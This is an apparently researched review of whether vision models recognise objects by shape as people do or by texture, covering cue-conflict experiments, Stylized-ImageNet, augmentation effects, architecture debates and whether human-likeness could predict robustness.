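# Human-like visual strategy in AI models: whether it survives scaling and whether it can serve as a safety signal

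## What does it mean for a vision model to see as people do?

A model's visual strategy is the image information that determines its answer, such as an object's outline, its surface texture or the scene behind it. The strategy is human-like to the degree that the model recognises objects from the same information people use. This is different from accuracy, which measures only how often the answer is right. The distinction drew wide attention in 2018, when researchers found that image-recognition networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape. It matters to neuroscientists, who use these networks as models of the brain, and to engineers, who want to predict how a network will fail.

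### How an image model learns

An image classifier is a function that takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out a label. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which usually start out random. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the classifier, scores each answer against the label with a formula known as the loss, and nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. In symbols, training looks for a function $f$ that makes

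$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

small. Here $X$ is a picture, $Y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss, and $P$ the distribution, meaning the whole population of labelled pictures from which the training set is a sample. Nothing in the expression concerns which features of $X$ the function uses. Any feature that lowers the loss will do.

Most of the research starts from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the collection's makers used image search engines to find pictures of each class, then paid several crowd workers per picture to confirm that the object was there. The standard version has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, plus 50,000 photographs for checks during development and 100,000 for the final test. A hand check of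 1,500 test images found only five labeling errors, but the labels just name the object and don't indicate what in the picture makes it a whippet or a teapot.

For much of the past decade, the usual image classifier was a convolutional network (CNN), which applies small learned filters across the image, layer after layer. Early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of those patterns. Because the same filter runs over every position, a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The design therefore builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. ResNets, a common baseline in this literature, are CNNs.

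A vision transformer (ViT) starts with fewer assumptions about images than a CNN. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented a design that cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. The next layers let every patch exchange information with every other, however far apart they are. At the start of training, the position codes hold no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn that from examples, which requires more training data. When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, but with 14 million to 300 million pictures they matched or beat the best CNNs of the day.

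Vision-language models take images and text together, or learn about images from their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, an early and much-studied example that learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* page, its training task was to pick which of 32,768 snippets of text had accompanied a given picture. To classify a picture with CLIP, one supplies the names of the classes and checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" fits the picture better. Today's chat assistants are more general vision-language models that take a picture and a question and write an answer.

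Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the compute, which is the total calculation used in training. In the ViT experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters on 1.3 million, 14 million or 303 million images. On the largest image set, the middle-sized model took about 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips and the biggest about 2,500. These quantities interact. When trained only on ImageNet, the 307-million-parameter models did worse than the 86-million-parameter ones, and the full benefit of size appeared only with 303 million images. So a claim that a property "improves with scale" is vague unless one knows which quantity increased. Because data may matter where model size does not, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues,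 2021) treated training-set size, from one million to one billion images, as a variable separate from architecture and training objective.

### Equal accuracy, different information

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also bigger. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. All three give the right answer on new pictures with the same arrangement, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes around.

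Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. The intended rule depends on what people want from the system, so people cannot identify it from the pictures alone. The architecture can affect which shortcuts a network learns. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because its filters treat all positions alike, but it could still have counted white pixels.

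The same problem occurs in photographs, where it is less obvious. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can do well on cows by detecting grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous.

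Vision-language models may take a shortcut that doesn't involve the image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading image-reading models and human radiologists on held-out questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a comparable result for an older model, GPT-4o, which answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used visual test, with no image. These experiments show that models can do well on these benchmarks without the images. They don't show that a model ignores the image when it has one, but a high score can't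 rule that out.

### Four senses of "human-like"

There is a standing temptation to assume that whatever does a task as well as people do must do it the way people do. Geirhos and colleagues call this the same strategy assumption, and illustrate it with rats that seemed able to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd given how poor a rat's colour vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. To catch this sort of thing in a network, researchers have to compare it with people on something other than its score, and they have settled on several comparisons that often go by the same name:

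- For cue preference, they show people and models pictures in which two cues disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin, and compare their shape bias, which *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) computes as the share of shape answers among the answers that name either cue.
- For errors, they give people and models the same images and compare which ones each gets wrong, counting only the overlap "beyond what accuracy alone forces", as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) puts it.
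- For image regions, they compare the parts of a picture that people mark as important for recognising the object with an attribution map, a calculation of which pixels most affect the model's answer, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) do in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*.
- For the brain, they compare the activity of a model's internal units with recordings from neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, the late stage of the primate visual pathway most closely tied to recognising objects.

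The "human" side of the comparison also varies, and the neural recordings come from another species. In the error experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people in a dark laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 16 broad categories. The region maps that Linsley and colleagues use come from an online game in which players highlight whatever they consider diagnostic, without such a short time limit.

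The four measures also differ in how directly they bear on visual strategy. A cue-conflict image directly tests which of two kinds of information determines the answer, but only for those two kinds and only in odd pictures. A region map shows where the decisive information is, but not what it is. Shared errors are circumstantial evidence, because two observers who get the same pictures wrong may be using the same features, or the pictures may simply be hard. Neural alignment concerns activity inside the model, and a model's units could track the activity of neurons even if its final answer doesn't depend on the part that matches.

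A model could resemble people on one measure and differ from them on another. For example, if a classifier identified cats by the fur on the head, its region maps would agree with people's, because people look at the head too, but it would misclassify a cat with elephant skin. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 models' scores on 69 measures of similarity to human or monkey vision. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models and 0 would mean unrelated rankings. In a smaller set of 42 models, agreement with human attention maps had no significant correlation with any other measure. The two models with the best overall score on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that averages behavioural and neural results, ranked 71st and 75th on the neural results alone.

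Some of that disagreement may be noise, and Ahlert and colleagues say their reading assumes the individual measures are sound. But if their reading is even roughly right, "human-like" covers several properties, and a finding about shape bias cannot substitute for one about errors or the brain.

### Why anyone would want it as a safety signal

A safety signal is a measurement taken before deployment that predicts how a model will behave on untested inputs. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor safety signal because the test pictures are too similar to the training pictures. When engineers split a collection at random into a training set and a test set, both sets share the same cameras, photographers' habits and backgrounds, such as grass under cows. A good test score therefore supports predictions about more pictures of that kind, but not about out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance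 on inputs that differ in kind from the training data, such as sketches or noisy images.

An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows how wide the gap can be. They trained the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test the fifty networks were nearly indistinguishable, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated versions. The effect was milder in a system for detecting eye disease, where ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test.

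OpenAI compares the problem to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions, and tested the comparison on CLIP. Fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by almost 10%, but did not improve its average performance on seven other datasets meant to measure robustness.

One remedy is to test on altered pictures too, and researchers do, using fog, blur, sketches, rotated objects and many other changes. Each test covers a change that somebody thought of. Human-likeness is appealing because it might also help with changes nobody thought of. People recognise objects despite many changes of lighting, style and setting, so the information they rely on must survive those changes. If a model relied on the same information, it should also recognise objects despite those changes, including ones missing from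 every test set. Where it did fail, it might fail in ways people could anticipate.

A high score on a human-likeness test does not establish that a model uses a human strategy, because the model can match people on the test pictures and still use a different strategy elsewhere. Accuracy tests have the same limitation. A low score is also not in itself a fault, since a human strategy is not always wanted. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine or safety-critical work the aim may be to improve on human performance, and Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar strategies of large networks could be valuable for reading biomedical images.

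Whether a human-like strategy survives scaling depends on whether models use more or less of the information that people use as the models' parameters, data and compute grow. Whether it can serve as a safety signal depends on whether a model's human-likeness score helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, beyond what its accuracy already predicts. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because human-likeness could fade as models grow and still identify the more robust models within each generation, or it could rise steadily with scale without helping to predict behaviour on such inputs.

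## How was texture bias found, and what causes it?

For most of the 2010s, the standard account of convolutional networks was that their layers combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. Some evidence supported this. Units in late layers often respond to object parts, and in one experiment networks relied more on shape than on colour, as young children do when they learn the names of things. Other findings fitted the account badly. Networks were poor at recognising sketches, which keep an object's outline but lose its surface, yet they did well on pictures that a program had scrambled into pure texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or on texture, and much of the later work on the question either reuses its images or disputes its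 conclusions.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers used 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also used 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so its texture was a picture crowded with bottles. The study included four CNNs trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The researchers kept only pictures that all four classified correctly.

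Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture by reducing objects to silhouettes or edges. The networks did much worse than people. But ImageNet contains almost nothing like a line drawing, so the networks might have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. The researchers therefore kept both shape and texture in each image but made them indicate different objects.

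They did so with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the manner of another. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains, the method equates shape with a network's "content features" and texture with statistics of its responses, such as the Gram matrix. If a layer has $c$ filters, write the responses of filter $i$ at each position $p$ in the picture as $X_{ip}$. The Gram matrix is then

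$$G_{ij} = \sum_p X_{ip}X_{jp}$$

Each entry in a Gram matrix records how strongly two filters respond together, summed over the whole picture, so it contains no information about where they respond. To make a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the program adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of elephant skin, while keeping the content features close to those of a cat photograph. ResNet-50 labelled one such picture an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability.

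Pairing 16 shapes with 16 textures gives 256 combinations, and five pictures of each make 1,280 images. The researchers left 80 of these out of the score because their shape and texture come from the same category and so don't conflict.

The study consisted of nine experiments with 97 people and 48,560 trials in total, though only ten people did the main cue-conflict task. In each trial, a person looked at a fixation square, saw the picture for 200 milliseconds, and then saw a burst of visual noise. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with a one-pass network fairer. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the picture, but the stated trial length of 2,200 milliseconds matches only 200.) The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers gave instructions that favoured neither cue and told people there was no right or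 wrong answer. For the networks, they mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that named either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### What the score counts

If $n_s$ is the number of answers that name the shape and $n_t$ the number that name the texture, then

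$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Suppose a model gives 160 shape answers, 640 texture answers and 480 answers that name neither, such as "boat" for the elephant-skinned cat. Its shape bias is 160/(160 + 640), or 20%, because the 480 other answers are not counted. A model that gave 16 shape answers, 64 texture answers and 1,200 others would also score 20%, although it recognised almost nothing.

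Models often name neither the shape nor the texture, and shape bias doesn't count those answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape on 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture on 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 19.5%, which ignores two in five of the model's answers. Because the score is a ratio, it can also rise when a model gets worse at texture without getting better at shape, which matters for some of the results below.

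Two control experiments suggest that the human preference for shape is robust. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to go by shape, the answers barely differed from those in the neutral condition. When they told another ten to ignore shape and click on the texture, people still mostly chose the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the same data that people given the texture instruction identified the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. People may be unable to ignore shape, or some of the textures may be hard to name.

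In a third control, 32 people saw silhouettes filled with a texture, such as a cat silhouette filled with elephant skin. People again went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) independently used a similar design with 40 pictures and a network called VGG-19. The network showed at most a weak preference for texture, giving the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's in 23 pictures and a lower one in 17. The difference between kinds of object was much larger, with the shape's label more probable for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Often the network favoured neither label, as when it classified an aeroplane with otter fur as a hatchet, a nail or a hook.

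The size of the bias therefore depends on the object and on how the conflict between shape and texture is created. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the test only shows which cue a model follows when the two disagree, not how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph. But in the style-transfer test, the gap between 95.9% and the networks' scores is too large for these details to explain.

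### ImageNet is solvable from small patches

If networks go by texture, it must be possible to score well on ImageNet that way. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well, by building a network that cannot use the overall shape of a large object. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which look at a single position. As a result no unit in the last layer can draw on more than a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The network, called BagNet, scores each square for each class and averages the scores:

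$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot\phi(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $N$ squares, $\phi$ turns it into a list of 2,048 features, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. Since the sum does not depend on where each square came from, five loose wheels would be better evidence for "bicycle" than a real bicycle with two.

With squares of 17×17 pixels, about 0.6% of a standard 224×224 picture, BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time. That is about as good as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for vision. With 33×33 squares, BagNet reached 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because each square has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could see which squares the network had relied on. It recognised the tench, a large fish, largely by fingers against a greenish background, because photos of tench tend to show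 someone holding the fish up as a trophy.

This shows that ImageNet images can mostly be labeled without global shape, but ordinary networks have access to the whole image and may still use it. VGG-16 does behave much like a bag of patches. Scrambling images into textures only lowered its accuracy from 90.1% to 79.4%, and masking one part of an image had little effect on how it used parts more than 30 pixels away. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined distant parts more, so the description fits them less well.

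### Training on pictures with useless textures

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a network doesn't need to learn shape if texture is enough for ImageNet, and that making texture useless could change this. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps most of each object's outline, but the object's texture no longer indicates its class. Tests with BagNets confirm that the local cues are largely gone. A BagNet using 9×9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on the stylised pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

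That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, with no change to its architecture. But its first guess on normal photographs was right only 60.2% of the time, down from 76.1%. Training on both sets together raised this to 74.6%. Joint training also reduced the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. This score combines mistakes on 15 kinds of damaged picture, including noise, blur and fog, none of which were in the training set.

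Geirhos and colleagues started with weights already trained on ImageNet, so the 60.2% is weaker evidence that shape features carry over to photographs. Style transfer also produced both the stylised training pictures and the test images. Although the algorithms differed, a network trained to ignore repainted surfaces was still partly prepared for the test. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% but a corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's. Shape bias alone therefore doesn't explain the drop to 69.3, and it remains open whether shape bias causes robustness at all.

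### The case for the training data

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their main evidence is that the same ResNet-50 can classify mostly by texture or mostly by shape, depending on the pictures it is trained on. AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The bias isn't peculiar to ImageNet, though, since a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a similar one. If the training data cause the bias, the cause is something that large photograph collections share.

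To find what causes texture bias, Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is hard for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures that each had a shape and a texture, using the shape as the label in one run and the texture in another. The cleanest of their three picture sets used Navon figures, which are large letters made out of small copies of another letter. The "shape" and the "texture" are the same 26 letters at different sizes, so neither is inherently harder to tell apart. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples and in less time.

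Hermann and colleagues then studied augmentation, the random changes that a training program makes to each picture. The most common is the random crop, which cuts out a rectangle covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When they used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet, and from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16. Cropping may also help explain an oddity in the original results. The AlexNet that scored 42.9% was an older version built in different software, and a version trained with the usual random crops scored 25.3%.

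Changes to a picture's appearance had a larger effect when combined. Hermann and colleagues distorted colours, blurred pictures and added noise, all of which are closer to what eyes and cameras meet in real life than an oil painting of a lemur is. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above it:

| ResNet-50 training | Names shape | Names texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
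| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to 75% of pictures, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

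The network does get better at recognising shape, since the share of images on which it names the shape more than triples. But its ordinary accuracy falls by five and a half points, and the largest single loss, 2.4 points, comes when the small crops are removed. This may explain why texture bias is so common, because engineers choose training settings by their accuracy on photographs like the training set, and small crops improve that accuracy.

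The training objective, the task the network learns to perform, had a smaller and less consistent influence. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with several self-supervised objectives, which are tasks generated automatically from unlabelled pictures. They then froze the learned filters and trained a classifier on top. With ResNet-50, shape bias was 21.9% after ordinary training, 32.3% after training to predict how far a picture had been rotated, and 14.4% after Exemplar, which trains the network to give altered copies of a picture similar internal descriptions. SimCLR, a later method built on a similar idea, gave 37.0%.

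The SimCLR result does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because SimCLR also uses heavy colour distortion and blur. An ordinary labelled network trained with those same augmentations reached 40.4%. The rotation result is also weaker than it looks. The rotation network scored higher than the standard one almost entirely because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8% of images, compared with 48.2%). It named the shape about as often (14.2%, compared with 13.5%).

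Hermann and colleagues also found that the texture-biased networks still held information about shape. They trained a linear classifier to identify an image's shape category from the activity of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and it was right 77.9% of the time, against 65.6% for texture. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to read in the final stages, where the network turns its features into an answer. *Shape or Texture* (Islam and colleagues, 2021) found that a CNN learns most of its shape information in the first few passes through the training data. Much of the bias therefore lies in which of its information the network uses to decide.

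### The case against convolution

Kayyam (2026) rejects this diagnosis in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam argues that the bias comes from the design of feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes from input to output without feedback, and that neither more data nor better augmentation will remove it. Kayyam blames small filters, which favour fine local patterns over long-range structure, and pooling, which merges the responses of neighbouring positions so that small shifts don't matter, but also discards the spatial relations that make up a shape. On this view, augmentation may change a network's answers, but it leaves this mechanism in place, and the bias comes back when conditions change.

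Kayyam supports the argument with an experiment on 28×28-pixel images. In training, every square was striped and every circle dotted, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. The objects varied in size and position, so the networks couldn't rely on location, and Kayyam used no data augmentation. The experiment compared four kinds of network: a CNN, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no built-in notion of space, and a "sparse" CNN, which keeps only its strongest responses. All four were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified the objects by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN relied on shape more than the others did, but that advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard small-image datasets,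 one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

This evidence about convolution in particular has a problem. The MLP has no local filters or pooling, and Kayyam included it because any texture reliance there "must emerge from data alone". If the MLP also follows texture, at least part of the effect comes from the pictures. Stripes and dots may be easier to tell apart than a small square and a small circle. Kayyam concedes something close to this, noting that it is much harder to remove shape while keeping texture than to remove texture while keeping shape.

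An earlier study shows the same difficulty more clearly than the sparse network does. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, took AlexNet and VGG-16 networks already trained on ImageNet and, without further training, set all but the strongest 10% or 20% of responses in each channel to zero. The networks' shape bias then roughly matched or exceeded that of the best vision transformers in the comparison. Pictures reconstructed from the strong responses showed the layout of objects, while those reconstructed from the weak responses showed local texture. So a structural change can shift the bias with no new data, as Kayyam says. But the filters were still convolutional, and they had learned usable shape information from ordinary photographs.

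Texture bias may depend more on how much of the picture effectively influences a network's output than on convolution itself. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 pixels wide instead of the usual 3. Its shape bias was much higher than that of ResNet-152. A version of RepLKNet with 3×3 filters scored about the same as ResNet-152, so the rest of the design doesn't explain the gain. Stacking more layers with small filters is less effective, because a network's effective reach grows in proportion to filter width but only with the square root of depth. In ResNet-152, half of the influence on a central output unit came from 3.9% of the picture's area, compared with 43.2% in RepLKNet.

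This would also explain why Hermann and colleagues found similar shape biases in a standard ResNet-50 (23.2%) and a version that replaced every convolution with attention, the mechanism of vision transformers (20.2%). Each position in the attention network could attend only to a neighbourhood 7 positions wide, so the experiment changed the mechanism but kept the short reach, and its result doesn't rule out architecture as a cause. The RepLKNet researchers also found a low shape bias in Swin, a transformer whose attention works within small windows, when they trained it on ImageNet alone.

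Reach doesn't fully explain texture bias either. *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023) reports that widening the filters within one family of models made the models encode more shape information, but *CAM Back Again* (2024) compared three large-filter CNNs and found no simple relation between reach and shape bias.

### What would settle it

The disagreement is partly about what to explain. Hermann and colleagues found that a CNN can learn shape when only shape predicts the label. Kayyam asked which cue a network adopts when both shape and texture predict it, which is closer to the situation in ordinary photographs. A CNN could be able to learn shape and still use texture whenever texture also predicts the label.

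An experiment could combine the strengths of both designs by training networks on Navon figures in which the large and small letters both predict the label, then testing them on figures in which the two letters predict different labels. The two cues would be equally hard to tell apart, and it is unclear whether that is true of stripes and circles. If CNNs relied on the small letters while networks with a wide reach relied on the large ones, that would be good evidence that architecture causes the bias. If all the networks relied on the same cue, that would largely rule out architecture as the cause.

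Kayyam's claim that the bias comes back could also be tested by taking a CNN that had become shape-biased through augmentation, continuing to train it on plain photographs, and tracking its shape bias. The Stylized-ImageNet results hint at such a return, since extra training on ordinary ImageNet after joint training raised the corruption error from 69.3 to 73.8, but corruption error measures robustness rather than shape bias. The data explanation also predicts a return to texture if relying on texture helps classify the plain photographs. It would be more telling if a CNN reverted faster than a network with a wider reach trained on the same pictures.

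Present evidence suggests that training, more than architecture, is the main cause of the low scores. Augmentation alone raised one architecture's score from 19.5% to 62.2%, and training on stylised pictures raised it to 81%, whereas replacing convolution with local attention changed it by three points. Architecture does contribute, but probably more through reach than through convolution itself.

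Kayyam could still be right about CNNs in one sense. Baker and colleagues rearranged silhouettes so that the local pieces of contour survived but the overall shape did not. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the fine detail of the contour and kept the overall shape, people had no trouble but the networks failed. A network can therefore respond to "shape" by detecting pieces of outline, such as an ear or a handle, without representing how they fit together. Burgert (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, goes further and argues that these CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. A network could score 81% on cue-conflict images either by representing the whole outline or by recognising fragments of it. Running Baker's two tests on the networks trained with stylised or augmented pictures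 would show which of these they do.

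## Does the cue-conflict test measure what it claims to?

Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their cue-conflict images that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture. That conclusion is broader than the score supports, because "recognising by texture" can refer to a network's preference, reliance or sensitivity. The score measures preference, which is the cue the network follows when two cues disagree. Reliance on a cue is the accuracy the network loses when that cue is removed from an ordinary photograph, and sensitivity to a cue is how well it names objects from that cue alone.

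The cue-conflict test measures only which cue a network prefers when shape and texture disagree, not how well it can use each one. A network that could identify every object equally well from its outline alone or its texture alone, but always went by texture when the two conflicted, would have a shape bias of 0%. Yet removing the texture from a photograph would not make it less accurate. Several groups have also argued that the test measures preference badly.

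### Texture in the background

Burgert has three complaints about the experiment. Style transfer repaints the whole picture, including the empty background, so an aeroplane in clock texture has pieces of clock all over the sky. A CNN adds up evidence from every position, so it has a much larger area of evidence for the clock than for the aeroplane. The textures also contain local shapes. The texture picture for a manufactured object is a crowd of such objects, so a boat painted in chair texture contains recognisable pieces of chair. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

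The complaint about the background is well supported. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture outside the object erased, and shape bias rose consistently. For ordinary networks, erasing the background raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised pictures had raised it on the original images, even though the networks themselves were unchanged.

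In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) built conflict images without style transfer. They took 100 digital 3D models in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and mailboxes, rendered each from 12 angles, and covered each view with each of 100 textures against a black background. In one set of 120,000 images, the object kept its shading and the shadows its parts cast on each other. In a matching set, the texture filled a flat silhouette.

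The five networks tested were ViT, Swin and three ResNet-50s with different training. On the flat silhouettes, their output matched the shape in 35% of images on average and the texture in 27%, for a shape bias of 56%. With shading, it matched the shape in 46% and the texture in 19%, and shape bias rose to 70%. Only Swin favoured texture, and only on the flat set. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat silhouettes, compared with 22% on the style-transfer images.

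The claim that texture usually determines the answer depends heavily on how the images are made. But the textures in this set may have been weak cues. A bathtub or a telephone is hard to recognise from a close-up of its surface, and people told to name the texture got only 56% of the flat silhouettes right.

The complaint about icons is less damaging. Cutler and colleagues' participants pressed keys instead of clicking on silhouettes, and still named shapes much better than textures. However, the researchers told them which cue to name, so the result shows their ability to name each cue rather than which one they would choose unprompted. Rerunning the original neutral task with written category names would show how much the icons contributed to the 95.9%.

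A bigger problem for the human score is that many of the textures are hard to recognize. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* describes a survey in which 22 people were asked to name both the shape and the texture of the original images. They got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right. They also agreed with each other less on texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Someone who can't identify the texture will pick the shape whether or not they prefer it. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

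### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert proposes a test without any conflict. It takes an ordinary photograph, damages one kind of information while sparing the others as far as possible, and measures how much of the original accuracy is left:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue suppressed}}{\text{accuracy on the original photographs}}$$

The researchers used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories from the 2018 experiment. They converted the pictures to greyscale to suppress colour. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. They suppressed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a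 list of written names, and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
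| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 performs fairly well without texture but badly without local shape. This counts against the idea that it mostly matches textures, since shuffling the pieces of an image disrupts local shape but leaves the texture inside each piece intact. Burgert concludes that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like texture bias in the cue-conflict test because the test's textures contained many local shapes.

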